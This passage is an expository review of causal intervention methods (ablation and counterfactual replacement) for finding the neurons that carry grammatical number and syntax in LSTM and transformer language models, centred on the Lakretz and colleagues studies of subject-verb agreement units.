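# Causal interventions on neurons for locating syntax-sensitive units in language models

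## Subject-verb agreement and what it means to intervene on a unit

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A unit, or neuron, is one of these numbers. No one assigns the units functions in advance. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, and whatever grammar it has learned lies somewhere in the units. To find the units that handle syntax, researchers use interventions, in which they overwrite a unit partway through a computation, let the rest run, and measure how the prediction changes. The prediction is usually the choice between the singular and plural forms of a verb.

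### The agreement test

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, illustrate the test with "the boy near the cars greets". The subject is "boy", so the verb has to be "greets". But the noun closest to the verb is "cars", and a model that simply followed the nearest noun would choose "greet". A noun that can pull the prediction the wrong way like this is an attractor. The experimenter feeds in the words up to "cars" and compares the probabilities of "greets" and "greet" as the next word. Varying the number of both nouns gives four conditions:

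| Input | Correct verb | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | greets | matching |
| the boy near the cars | greets | mismatching |
| the boys near the car | greet | mismatching |
| the boys near the cars | greet | matching |

Strictly speaking, the second noun is an attractor only in the mismatching rows, though later studies often use the word for all four.

The result can be scored by accuracy, which is the share of sentences in which the correct form gets the higher probability, or by a ratio. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) divide the probability of the wrong form by the probability of the right one, so values below 1 favour the right form. If a model gives the correct form "greets" a probability of 0.02 and "greet" 0.01, the ratio is 0.5. If "greet" gets 0.00002 instead, the ratio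 is 0.001. Both cases count as correct when measuring accuracy. This matters for interventions because changing a unit can shift the ratio a hundredfold without flipping a single answer. The two scores can also rank models differently. Finlayson and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-2 family picked the right form more often, but not always by a wider margin.

### How agreement became the standard test

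The test goes back to Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They wanted to know whether a network that reads words in sequence, with no built-in notion of sentence structure, can learn something that depends on structure. Agreement suits the purpose because any number of words can separate subject and verb, so a model with a fixed window can miss the subject, and because attractors make the rule of agreeing with the latest noun fail. Examples are also easy to collect, because the form of any present-tense verb in a corpus serves as the correct answer. Linzen and colleagues gathered about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia without marking the subjects by hand.

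The results of Linzen and colleagues explain why later work concentrates on the mismatching conditions. A small network trained to predict the verb's number made errors in only 0.83% of cases. But a version that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in just 4.2%, so roughly 95% of naturally occurring cases need no syntax. For singular subjects, the full network's error rate rose from 0.4% with no noun between subject and verb to 6.5% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. Even a Google language model that was very large for its time got 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of dependency.

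That verdict lasted less than two years. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained next-word predictors in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian and tuned them more carefully. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically for agreement. A model could get the verb right in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" by associating barking with dogs, so they also replaced every content word in their own test sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. This turned "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" into "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the model's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense ones, while Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to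 88.4%. The English model scored lower, at 81.0% and 74.1%, but these figures deserve less weight because they rest on only 41 original sentences. Lakretz and colleagues later analysed this English model unit by unit.

Attractors still affect agreement in newer models. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. The difference in surprisal between two verb forms is the ratio score on a logarithmic scale. The wrong form averaged 11.3 bits and the right form 5.5, which makes the wrong form about 56 times less probable. After a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the wrong form's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making that form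 about five times as probable. When the verb was inside a relative clause, the models' results differed, and none reproduced the human pattern.

None of these scores shows how a model arrives at its choice. A model that always agreed with the first noun of the sentence would get all four rows of the table right, and Lakretz and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that such networks succeed partly through shortcuts of this kind. A phrase like "the friend that the lawyers like" rules out that shortcut, since the verb agrees with the second noun, but a model could still use others. Averaging scores across conditions can also hide shortcuts. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) followed small models through training and scored each condition separately. When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first nearly always favoured "is", the more frequent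 word, so they did very well on singular subjects and very badly on plural ones. They then began matching the verb to the preceding noun, and accuracy dropped for singular subjects with a plural attractor, before improving in all conditions. The average over conditions showed little of this. Even perfect scores on every sentence type would not show which of a model's internal values determine its choice of verb.

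### Three things called a neuron

The literature uses "neuron" for three different kinds of number, and findings about one do not automatically carry over to another.

In an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual architecture for language models before transformers, a neuron is a memory cell. The network processes one word at a time and updates the same cells after each word. Learned multipliers called gates control what each cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The model of Gulordava and colleagues has two layers of 650 cells. After it has processed "the boy near the cars", anything it retains about "boy" has to be in the state of those 1,300 cells.

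A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, has a vector, or list of numbers, for each word position at each layer. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a neuron as one number in such a vector, the *k*-th coordinate for word *i* at layer *l*. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 layers with 768 coordinates each, which makes 9,216 such neurons at each word position. The largest has 76,800.

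The remaining kind lies inside a transformer layer, in its MLP block (multilayer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give its standard form as

Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector at one position. The matrix W₁ expands h into a much longer vector, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that longer vector separately, and W₂ compresses the result back to the original length. The hidden neurons are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁).

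There is a mathematical reason to distinguish hidden MLP neurons from the coordinates of a layer's output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, point out that where a network applies only linear operations, one can rewrite its vectors in a different coordinate system, adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. A model that stored "singular" in one coordinate could therefore behave identically to one that spread it over all 768, so a single coordinate of a layer's output need not mean anything. Hidden MLP neurons are somewhat more likely to be individually meaningful, because σ acts on each entry separately, which ties the computation to those entries. But many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Failing to find a number unit among layer outputs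 is thus only weak evidence that the model has no compact representation of number, because the representation may lie along a direction that doesn't match any single coordinate.

### How information reaches the verb

At each word position, a transformer starts with a vector that represents the word. Every layer adds the outputs of attention and an MLP block to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The MLP block processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention computes a weight for each position it can draw on (in models like GPT-2, the current and earlier ones) and adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions.

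In "the boy near the cars", the model predicts the verb from the vector at the last position, "cars". Information about the subject's number starts at "boy", so attention has to carry it to "cars", either directly or through other words. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced this route in BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018 that fills in a masked word using the context on both sides. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject lowered accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, while blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information evidently reached the verb through other words.

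In newer and larger models, the word position where an intervention has an effect shifts across layers in a similar way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a test on models including OLMo-2-13B, in which the correct continuation was the subject noun of an earlier sentence. The experimenters replaced the activation at one layer and one word with its counterpart from a sentence with a different subject. In early layers, the answer changed when they replaced the activation at the subject. In late layers, it changed when they replaced the activation at the final word. The task is not agreement, but the result is relevant to agreement experiments because it shows that the same intervention can have a large effect at one position and none at another.

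### Reading information out

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly looked for syntax with probing classifiers, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run a trained language model on many sentences, collect the activations at some layer, and train a second model, called a probe, to predict a property from those activations, such as whether the subject is singular. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property.

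A flexible probe may memorise which words are plural, so careful studies also train it on randomly assigned labels and check that it does much worse on those. A deeper problem is that a probe can find information the model never uses, because the model is not used again once its activations have been collected. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a property was the same in all of the model's training examples, so it could not have helped the model with its task, yet probes still learned to predict it from the activations.

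Lasri and colleagues could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. They then erased it by training a linear probe, removing the direction it relied on, and repeating this until no linear probe could recover the number. Erasing number at the subject hurt agreement up to layer 8 but not after that, although number was just as easy to read in the later layers, presumably because the information had already reached the verb's position. So a model can only use information that a flexible enough probe can recover, but a successful probe is far from enough to show that the model uses it.

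Work from 2026 finds the same gap in larger models and for other properties. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used an auxiliary network to split the model's activations into directions called features, then compared the features the probe relied on with those that drove the output. The overlap was about 12%. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations between words were easy to decode in Qwen3 14B but had little influence on its predictions. For grammatical number itself, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the small model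 Pythia-70M affect the verb.

### The recipe for an intervention

An intervention requires choosing a unit and a position. In an LSTM, a cell takes a new value at each word, and one can change that value at a single word or hold it fixed throughout the sentence. In a transformer, the layer also matters. A change at "boy" can influence the verb only through attention in later layers, so changing the final layer's output at "boy" cannot affect the word after "cars".

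Next comes the replacement value, and here the studies differ most:

- **Zero.** Lakretz and colleagues fixed each LSTM unit in turn at zero. This is simple, but zero is not always neutral. If a unit normally stays near 5, a value of 0 gives the rest of the network an input unlike anything it met in training, and some of the damage may come from that alone.
- **The average.** Setting the unit to its mean over many sentences keeps its usual level and removes only what was specific to this sentence.
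- **A counterfactual value.** Finlayson and colleagues ran the model on the same sentence with the number of the subject changed, recorded the unit's value, and inserted that value into the original run.

The first two are forms of ablation, which removes the unit's contribution. The third, counterfactual replacement, leaves the unit active but gives it the value for the other grammatical number. If the unit matters for number, the model's output should move towards the other verb form, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in performance.

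The model then recomputes everything downstream of the changed value, and the experimenter compares the output with that of the untouched run. In the earlier example, "the boy near the cars", the experimenter first runs "the boys near the cars" and stores the value of, say, coordinate 300 at layer 5 on the word "boys". The experimenter then runs the original sentence, overwrites the same coordinate on "boy" with the stored value, and measures how much the ratio of "greet" to "greets" rises. Averaging this over a few hundred sentences gives the unit's average effect, and doing the same for every unit gives a ranking.

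Vig and colleagues note an advantage over experiments in medicine, where no one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A model can process the same sentence with and without the change to the unit, so researchers can measure the effect on that sentence directly. The method also works on components whose output is more than a single number. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies it to subject-verb agreement in several languages by replacing the entire output of an attention head, one of the parallel attention operations within a layer.

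## Switching off single units in an LSTM: Lakretz and colleagues, 2019

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units that carry the subject's number to the verb in the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained. In this section, a unit is one of the network's 1,300 memory cells. The network could spread the information over hundreds of units, so that no single one mattered much, or keep it in one or two. Neuroscientists call such specialised cells "grandmother cells", after an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Ablation can distinguish the two arrangements, because removing a unit should do much more harm if that unit holds the information than if the information is spread out.

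### Seven sentence patterns and 1,300 ablations

The network turns each word into a vector of 650 numbers, passes the vector through two layers, and assigns a probability to each of 50,000 possible next words. Units 1 to 650 form the first layer and units 651 to 1,300 form the second. The network learned from Wikipedia text, with no extra training on agreement.

Lakretz and colleagues wrote seven sentence patterns, which they call tasks:

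| Task | Example | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 |
| namePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 |
| nounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 |
| nounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 |

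They filled the patterns at random from short word lists, such as 20 nouns for people and 15 verbs, chosen so that no combination was nonsensical. Varying whether the nouns before the verb were singular or plural gave 18 conditions of 600 sentences each. Conditions with two such nouns have two-letter names. PS, for example, means a plural subject and a singular second noun, as in "the boys near the car". They left relative clauses out of these tasks because the verb inside one has its own subject, which adds a second agreement problem. For comparison, they used the corpus sentences of Linzen and colleagues, which mix many constructions.

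They then held each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, throughout every sentence and measured accuracy in each condition. The synthetic tasks alone required running the model on about 14 million sentences.

### Two units stand out

Removing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, reduced accuracy far more than removing any other unit. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and a dash marks a loss of less than 10%.

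| Task and condition | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Adv, 2Adv (all conditions) | 99.3–100 | – | – |
| CoAdv, singular | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| CoAdv, plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| namePP, SS | 99.3 | – | – |
| namePP, PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| nounPP, SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| nounPP, SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| nounPP, PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| nounPP, PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
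| nounPPAdv, SS | 99.5 | – | – |
| nounPPAdv, SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| nounPPAdv, PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| nounPPAdv, PP | 99.8 | – | – |
| Corpus sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

In the synthetic tasks, removing unit 776 substantially reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. In the mismatching nounPP conditions, accuracy fell by 44 points without 776 and by 33 without 988. With 600 sentences per condition, sampling error is about two points.

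The units matter even without an attractor. In CoAdv sentences, which have no second noun before the verb, removing the relevant unit lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points. In Adv and 2Adv, where only one or two words separate the subject and verb, the loss stayed under 10%. Lakretz and colleagues call 776 and 988 long-range number units because the effect appears only when subject and verb are some distance apart. Distance isn't the only factor, though, since removing 776 did less damage in nounPPAdv sentences than in nounPP sentences, which are one word shorter.

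The effects of the two units are also asymmetric. Removing 776 hurt nounPP sentences even when both nouns were plural, while removing 988 did little when both were singular. On the corpus sentences, removing 776 lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, and removing 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues take this as an argument for controlled test sentences, since the corpus alone would not have revealed 988, the singular unit. The rarity of attractors in ordinary text doesn't explain why only 776 kept a large effect, because it should dilute the effects of both units. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, found no attractors in 94.7% of their 1.2 million test sentences.

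Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) offer a better explanation in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, having studied the same network without switching anything off. They split each activation into a part that stems from chosen inputs and a part that stems from everything else, then computed the choice of verb from one part alone. When they kept only the contribution of the gates' intercepts, which are constants that do not depend on the words, the network chose the singular verb in at least 93% of nounPP sentences. The network thus defaults to the singular and needs evidence from a plural subject to choose a plural verb. This fits the ablation results. Removing unit 776 removes part of the evidence for a plural verb, even when both nouns are plural. When unit 988 is removed, the default still supports the singular, and accuracy drops to about 50% only when a plural attractor intervenes.

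The singular default is surprising because the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often as the singular forms in the training text. Lakretz and colleagues had used that frequency to explain why the intact network does worse on SP than on PS sentences, since a network that falls back on common words will prefer the plural. Jumelet and colleagues did find a preference for plural forms in the intercepts of the output layer, so the network seems to have two opposing biases.

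### How a unit holds a number

To see how two units could do this work, Lakretz and colleagues recorded their activity word by word. The recordings are easier to follow with the equations of an LSTM at hand. For each word *t*, the network computes a forget gate, f:

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Vᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)

Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the layer's output after the previous word, and bᶠ is the intercept. The function σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. An input gate iₜ and an output gate oₜ follow the same formula with their own weights. The network also computes a candidate, the value that it could write into the cell, which lies between −1 and 1:

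c̃ₜ = tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Vᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ)

It then updates the cell c and produces the output h:

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ∘ means that each unit's gates multiply only that unit's own values. The forget gate sets how much of the old content the cell keeps, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the input gate sets how much of the candidate is written into the cell, on the same scale. Units influence one another only through hₜ₋₁, which feeds into every unit's gates and candidate at the next word.

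To carry the subject's grammatical number past an attractor, a unit has to store the number when the LSTM reads the subject, keep it and block new input until the verb, and then pass it on. The following table illustrates this for unit 988, the singular unit, on the words "the boy near the cars". The values are invented, but they follow the pattern in the recordings.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell afterwards |
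|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.14 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.14 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets the candidate in. At "cars", the candidate would push the cell in the opposite direction, but the input gate is closed. The network predicts the verb from its state after "cars", so the output gate must be open then. If it is fully open, the unit's output is tanh(−1.14), or about −0.81.

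The unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones. If these weights are −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet", the unit adds 1.63 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.63 from the score of "greet". The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so this difference of 3.26 multiplies the ratio of the probability of "greets" to that of "greet" by about 26. Setting the unit to zero removes that factor.

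If the subject is "boys", the singular unit's input gate stays closed and the plural unit, 776, stores the number instead. Its values are also negative, but its weights to the verb forms have the opposite signs.

In the recordings, unlike in the ideal scheme, the input gate is only partly closed at the word after the subject ("near" in the table). Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns like "the car keys", where the second noun determines the number, so the gate should not close completely after the first. The recorded value of the singular unit just before the verb is also below −1. Since no candidate can go below −1, the cell must have built up its content over more than one word.

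Other evidence shows that an attractor's number does reach the verb prediction to some extent. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used the same network and sentences but a different method. They calculated how strongly a noun's number affects the score of the correct verb relative to the wrong one, and divided that effect among the possible routes through the network. The attractor's number took the same main route as the subject's but had a smaller effect. When they replaced the candidate values at the attractor with their averages in both layers, mean accuracy in nounPP rose from 87% to 93%. Doing the same at the subject lowered it to 51%.

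Lu and colleagues also found that, among the 650 units of the second layer, 776 and 988 carried the most influence from the subject. This supports the ablation result well, because their method doesn't set units to zero. But each of the two units carried influence for both singular and plural subjects, even in Simple sentences, where ablating them had little effect. The names "singular", "plural" and "long-range" therefore describe the cases in which the network's performance depends on a unit, and the unit may contribute in others too. Lu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch arises because zero is not a neutral value for these units, a general difficulty with zero ablation that a later section discusses. In Simple sentences, other units also carry the number, which could also explain why ablation has little effect there.

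### Short-range number units

To find these other units, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the subject's number from the activity of all units except 776 and 988 when the network reads the subject. They then applied it at every word of the mismatching nounPP sentences. They scored its predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0.5 for random guesses and 0 for predictions that are consistently reversed.

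The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the attractor. The units still carried information about number at that point, but they now represented the attractor's number, in the same way they had represented the subject's a few words earlier. When Lakretz and colleagues decoded from unit 776 or 988 alone, the score remained high throughout.

Ten units in the second layer showed this pattern individually. Their activity at the subject predicted its number with an AUC above 0.9, and the prediction reversed when the attractor appeared. Like the long-range units, they have different weights to singular and plural verb forms. In effect, these short-range number units favor the verb form that agrees with the latest noun, which is correct whenever no attractor intervenes.

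To check that the network uses the ten units, Lakretz and colleagues ablated them all together and compared the result with ablating 1,000 random groups of ten. Accuracy on the easier tasks fell significantly more than with random groups (p < 0.01), and it also did when they ablated units 776 and 988 along with the ten. This supports the decoding result, but the p-values don't indicate how far accuracy fell. Random groups are also a fairly weak comparison, since most units in them probably have little to do with verb forms. A stricter test would use groups that are just as active, or just as strongly connected to verbs, but don't encode number.

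The short-range units may also account for many of the network's errors. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the correct number, even when the network got the verb wrong. They did not quantify this, but a result from Jumelet and colleagues also suggests it. On namePP sentences with a plural subject, such as "the boys near Pat", the intact network's accuracy was only 68.9%. When Jumelet and colleagues kept only the subject's contribution, accuracy rose to 98.3%, so the subject's number had reached the verb but other influences had outweighed it.

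The short-range units only partly explain what happens after an ablation. If they alone determined the verb once 776 was gone, the network would follow the attractor and accuracy on PS sentences would be close to zero, but it was 48%. Something else must still favour the plural, perhaps the output layer's preference for common forms or further units with a weaker record of the subject. A search that ablates one unit at a time easily misses such units. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) later searched for sets of units and recovered 776 and 988, along with several that Lakretz and colleagues had not found.

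### The syntax units and unit 1150

The gates of units 776 and 988 have to open and close at the right words, so something in the network must indicate where the subject's phrase begins and when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that represent sentence structure. They measured structure by syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls back to 2 at "are", because the long subject phrase has ended.

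Depth tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words could appear to track structure. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues selected 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that position and depth were uncorrelated. They then fitted a linear regression to predict depth from the activity of all units, and it explained 85% of the variance on held-out sentences. A few units had weights more than three standard deviations from the mean, and they call these the syntax units.

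They ablated the syntax units together and again compared the result with 1,000 random groups of equal size. Agreement became significantly worse in nounPP with a singular subject and a plural attractor (p < 0.001), in both mismatching conditions of nounPPAdv (p = 0.011 and 0.034) and on the corpus sentences (p = 0.024). For nounPP with a plural subject and a singular attractor, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

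One of these units, 1150, had a particularly clear pattern of activity. Its activity rose at the subject, stayed high up to the verb, and then dropped sharply. Its weights to the two number units are also exceptional. The table shows them as z-scores, the number of standard deviations between each weight and the mean of all recurrent weights feeding the same gate. Before comparing the weights, Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each one by the maximum activity of the unit it comes from.

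| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored number when new nouns appear. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the number units can store the number of a new subject. Lakretz and colleagues call the positive signal a "remember flag" and the negative signal an "update flag".

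The number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but an active number unit has a negative value, so it pushes the other's gates towards 0. A unit whose gates are both at 0 neither keeps its old content nor takes in anything new, so the network is unlikely to signal singular and plural at once. None of the other syntax units had an equally interpretable pattern or a clear connection to 776 and 988.

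### Which claims rest on ablation

The overall account combines several kinds of evidence, and only some of it comes from interventions:

| Claim | Ablation | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 776 and 988 carry number over a distance | Each unit alone | Recordings, decoding, weights to verb forms |
| Ten short-range units support agreement with nearby subjects | As a group | Decoding, weights to verb forms |
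| Units that encode depth help agreement across another noun | As a group | Regression |
| The gates write, protect and release the number | None | Recordings |
| Unit 1150 controls these gates | No separate result | Recordings, weights to the gates |

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units, even though the conclusion about syntax depends heavily on that unit. Ablating the syntax units as a group showed that the group matters, but not which units in it do. Lakretz and colleagues had already ablated 1150 on its own in their first experiment, which covered all 1,300 units. They report that only ablating 776 or 988 consistently reduced performance in the difficult mismatching conditions to about chance. If 1150 alone controlled the gates, removing it should have done about as much harm as removing a number unit. Either other units can take over its role,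 or it has less control than its weights suggest.

The z-scores do not settle this, because each gate adds up 650 recurrent inputs, and many ordinary inputs can together outweigh an exceptional one. If the other 649 varied independently and were all at their maximum, their sum would typically deviate from its mean by about 25 standard deviations of a single weight. At a third of their maximum, it would still deviate by about 8. By this rough estimate, unit 1150 is an important influence on the gates, but not necessarily the decisive one.

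A more direct test would be to give unit 1150 a negative value just before "cars" in "the boy near the cars". The account predicts that the singular unit would then lose its content, the plural unit would store the attractor's number, and the network would choose "greet". There is some evidence from other networks that single syntax units can matter. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) found such units by ablating single units in French LSTMs.

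### Structure or a surface rule

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial heuristics cannot entirely explain how the network handles subject-verb agreement, and that the network has "to some extent" learned to build and use syntactic structure. The main alternative explanation is that the network makes the verb agree with the first noun of the sentence.

The ablation results can't show whether units 776 and 988 store the number of the subject or of the first noun, because the first noun is the subject in all seven tasks. A network that stored the first noun's number until the verb would need units just like these, and removing them would have the same effects. Separating the two explanations requires sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, such as "Near the cars the boy greets the guy".

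The better evidence for structure comes from unit 1150. Lakretz and colleagues recorded its activity in sentences with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, including some with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs. The unit remained active past the embedded verbs, and its activity dropped only after the main verb. A rule that holds the subject's number until the next verb would have released the number too early. A more elaborate surface rule could still work, such as one that skips a verb after the word "that". The recordings also show only average activity, so they don't establish that the network relies on unit 1150 to get such sentences right.

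The regression on syntactic depth adds less evidence. Separating depth from word position removes one surface cue, but others remain. In the example above, depth goes up at "of" and down at "are", so units that respond to prepositions and verbs could predict much of the change in depth without representing a tree.

Kuncoro and colleagues trained LSTMs of different sizes and counted errors by the number of attractors. Their largest network's error rate was 1.3% with no attractors, 3.0% with one, 5.7% with two, 9.7% with three and 13.8% with four. These networks make so few errors after one attractor that they must be doing more than following the latest noun, but they shouldn't get steadily worse with more attractors if they reliably identify the subject. This pattern fits fairly well with the account by Lakretz and colleagues, in which a long-range record of the subject competes with short-range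 units that follow the latest noun.

Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found the same cumulative effect of attractors in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, but not in people. In complex sentences with relative clauses, the networks made more errors while people made fewer. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) reports that an LSTM performed poorly on many constructions when tested with minimal pairs for agreement, reflexive pronouns and words like "any". However, *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) reports that agreement accuracy rises with a network's ability to distinguish the subject from other nouns. This is what one would expect if the networks used syntactic relations, though it is only a correlation.

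The strongest evidence against LSTMs using syntactic structure comes from French participle agreement. In "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("the offers that the director has accepted"), the participle agrees with the object, "offres". Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, sorted such sentences by how many of four surface rules gave the right answer. The rules made the participle agree with the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or the majority of words marked for number. Their LSTMs scored 96.4% when all four rules were right, but only 34.9% when none was. Their Transformers, trained on the same text, scored 99.0% and 74.1%.

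Li and colleagues then scrambled the words before the participle, which destroys the syntax. On the sentences where no rule worked, the LSTMs' accuracy fell only from 34.9% to 30.2%, while the transformers' fell from 74.1% to 32.6%. The LSTMs had therefore gained very little from word order in these sentences. Part of their failure may be a bias towards the singular, since they got only about half of all plural participles right. Lakretz and colleagues studied a different LSTM, on an easier construction in another language, so the result does not show that unit 1150 tracks only surface cues. It still makes it unsafe to conclude from one unit's behaviour that LSTMs have a general grasp of sentence structure.

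The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the English network can track one subject waiting for its verb and remember that subject's number across the words in between. This is more than following the latest noun, but much less than representing a full syntactic tree. Because the network has one main unit each for singular and plural, and one signal that protects both, it can handle only one long dependency at a time. When one such dependency sits inside another, it should therefore make errors on the inner verb. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*.

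## Testing the LSTM account on nested sentences, Italian and grammatical gender

When one clause sits inside another, a network may have to track the number of two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", "boy" is the subject of "knows" and "farmer" is the subject of "watches". The network's long-range number units store the number of "boy" until "knows", so only the short-range units can store the number of "farmer". Those units switch to plural at "fathers", just before "watches". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb and succeed on the outer one, even though the outer verb is much farther from its subject.

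The prediction applies only if the inner subject appears before the outer subject's verb and another noun stands between the inner subject and its own verb. In "The boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters", the first verb comes before the second subject, so the units can clear the first number at "says" and then store the second. In "The boy that the farmer watches knows the daughters", no noun separates "farmer" from "watches", so the short-range units still hold the right number at "watches".

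### Number units in 20 Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues ran the test in Italian, on a network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. This network has the same design as the English one but handles nested sentences better. Italian also avoids the English imbalance in favour of plural verb forms, which arises because those forms are also used as infinitives.

They first had to check that the Italian network has long-range number units, so they repeated the single-unit ablations on sentences like "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("The boy next to the woman knows"). Unit 815, an LSTM cell in the second layer, stood out. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, but only from 98% to 95% with a singular subject and a plural attractor. These losses are much smaller than those in the English network, where removing unit 776 or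 988 lowered accuracy to about chance.

Unit 815 also differs from the English pair in encoding both numbers, with positive values after plural subjects and negative values after singular ones. Its value returns to around zero when there is no subject whose verb is still to come, so zero is a more natural neutral value for this unit than it may be for the English pair.

Lakretz and colleagues then trained 19 more networks on the same Italian text, changing only the random starting weights. Each of the 20 networks had at least one unit whose removal clearly reduced accuracy, but never to chance. They therefore removed units cumulatively, starting with the one whose removal alone had the largest effect. With plural subjects and singular attractors, mean accuracy dropped below 50% after two units and approached 10% as they removed more. A network that had only lost the subject's number would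 be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 10% means that the networks nearly always chose the singular. This matches the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in English. Because the default can hide the loss of a singular subject's number, the evidence for a handful of critical units is stronger for plural subjects.

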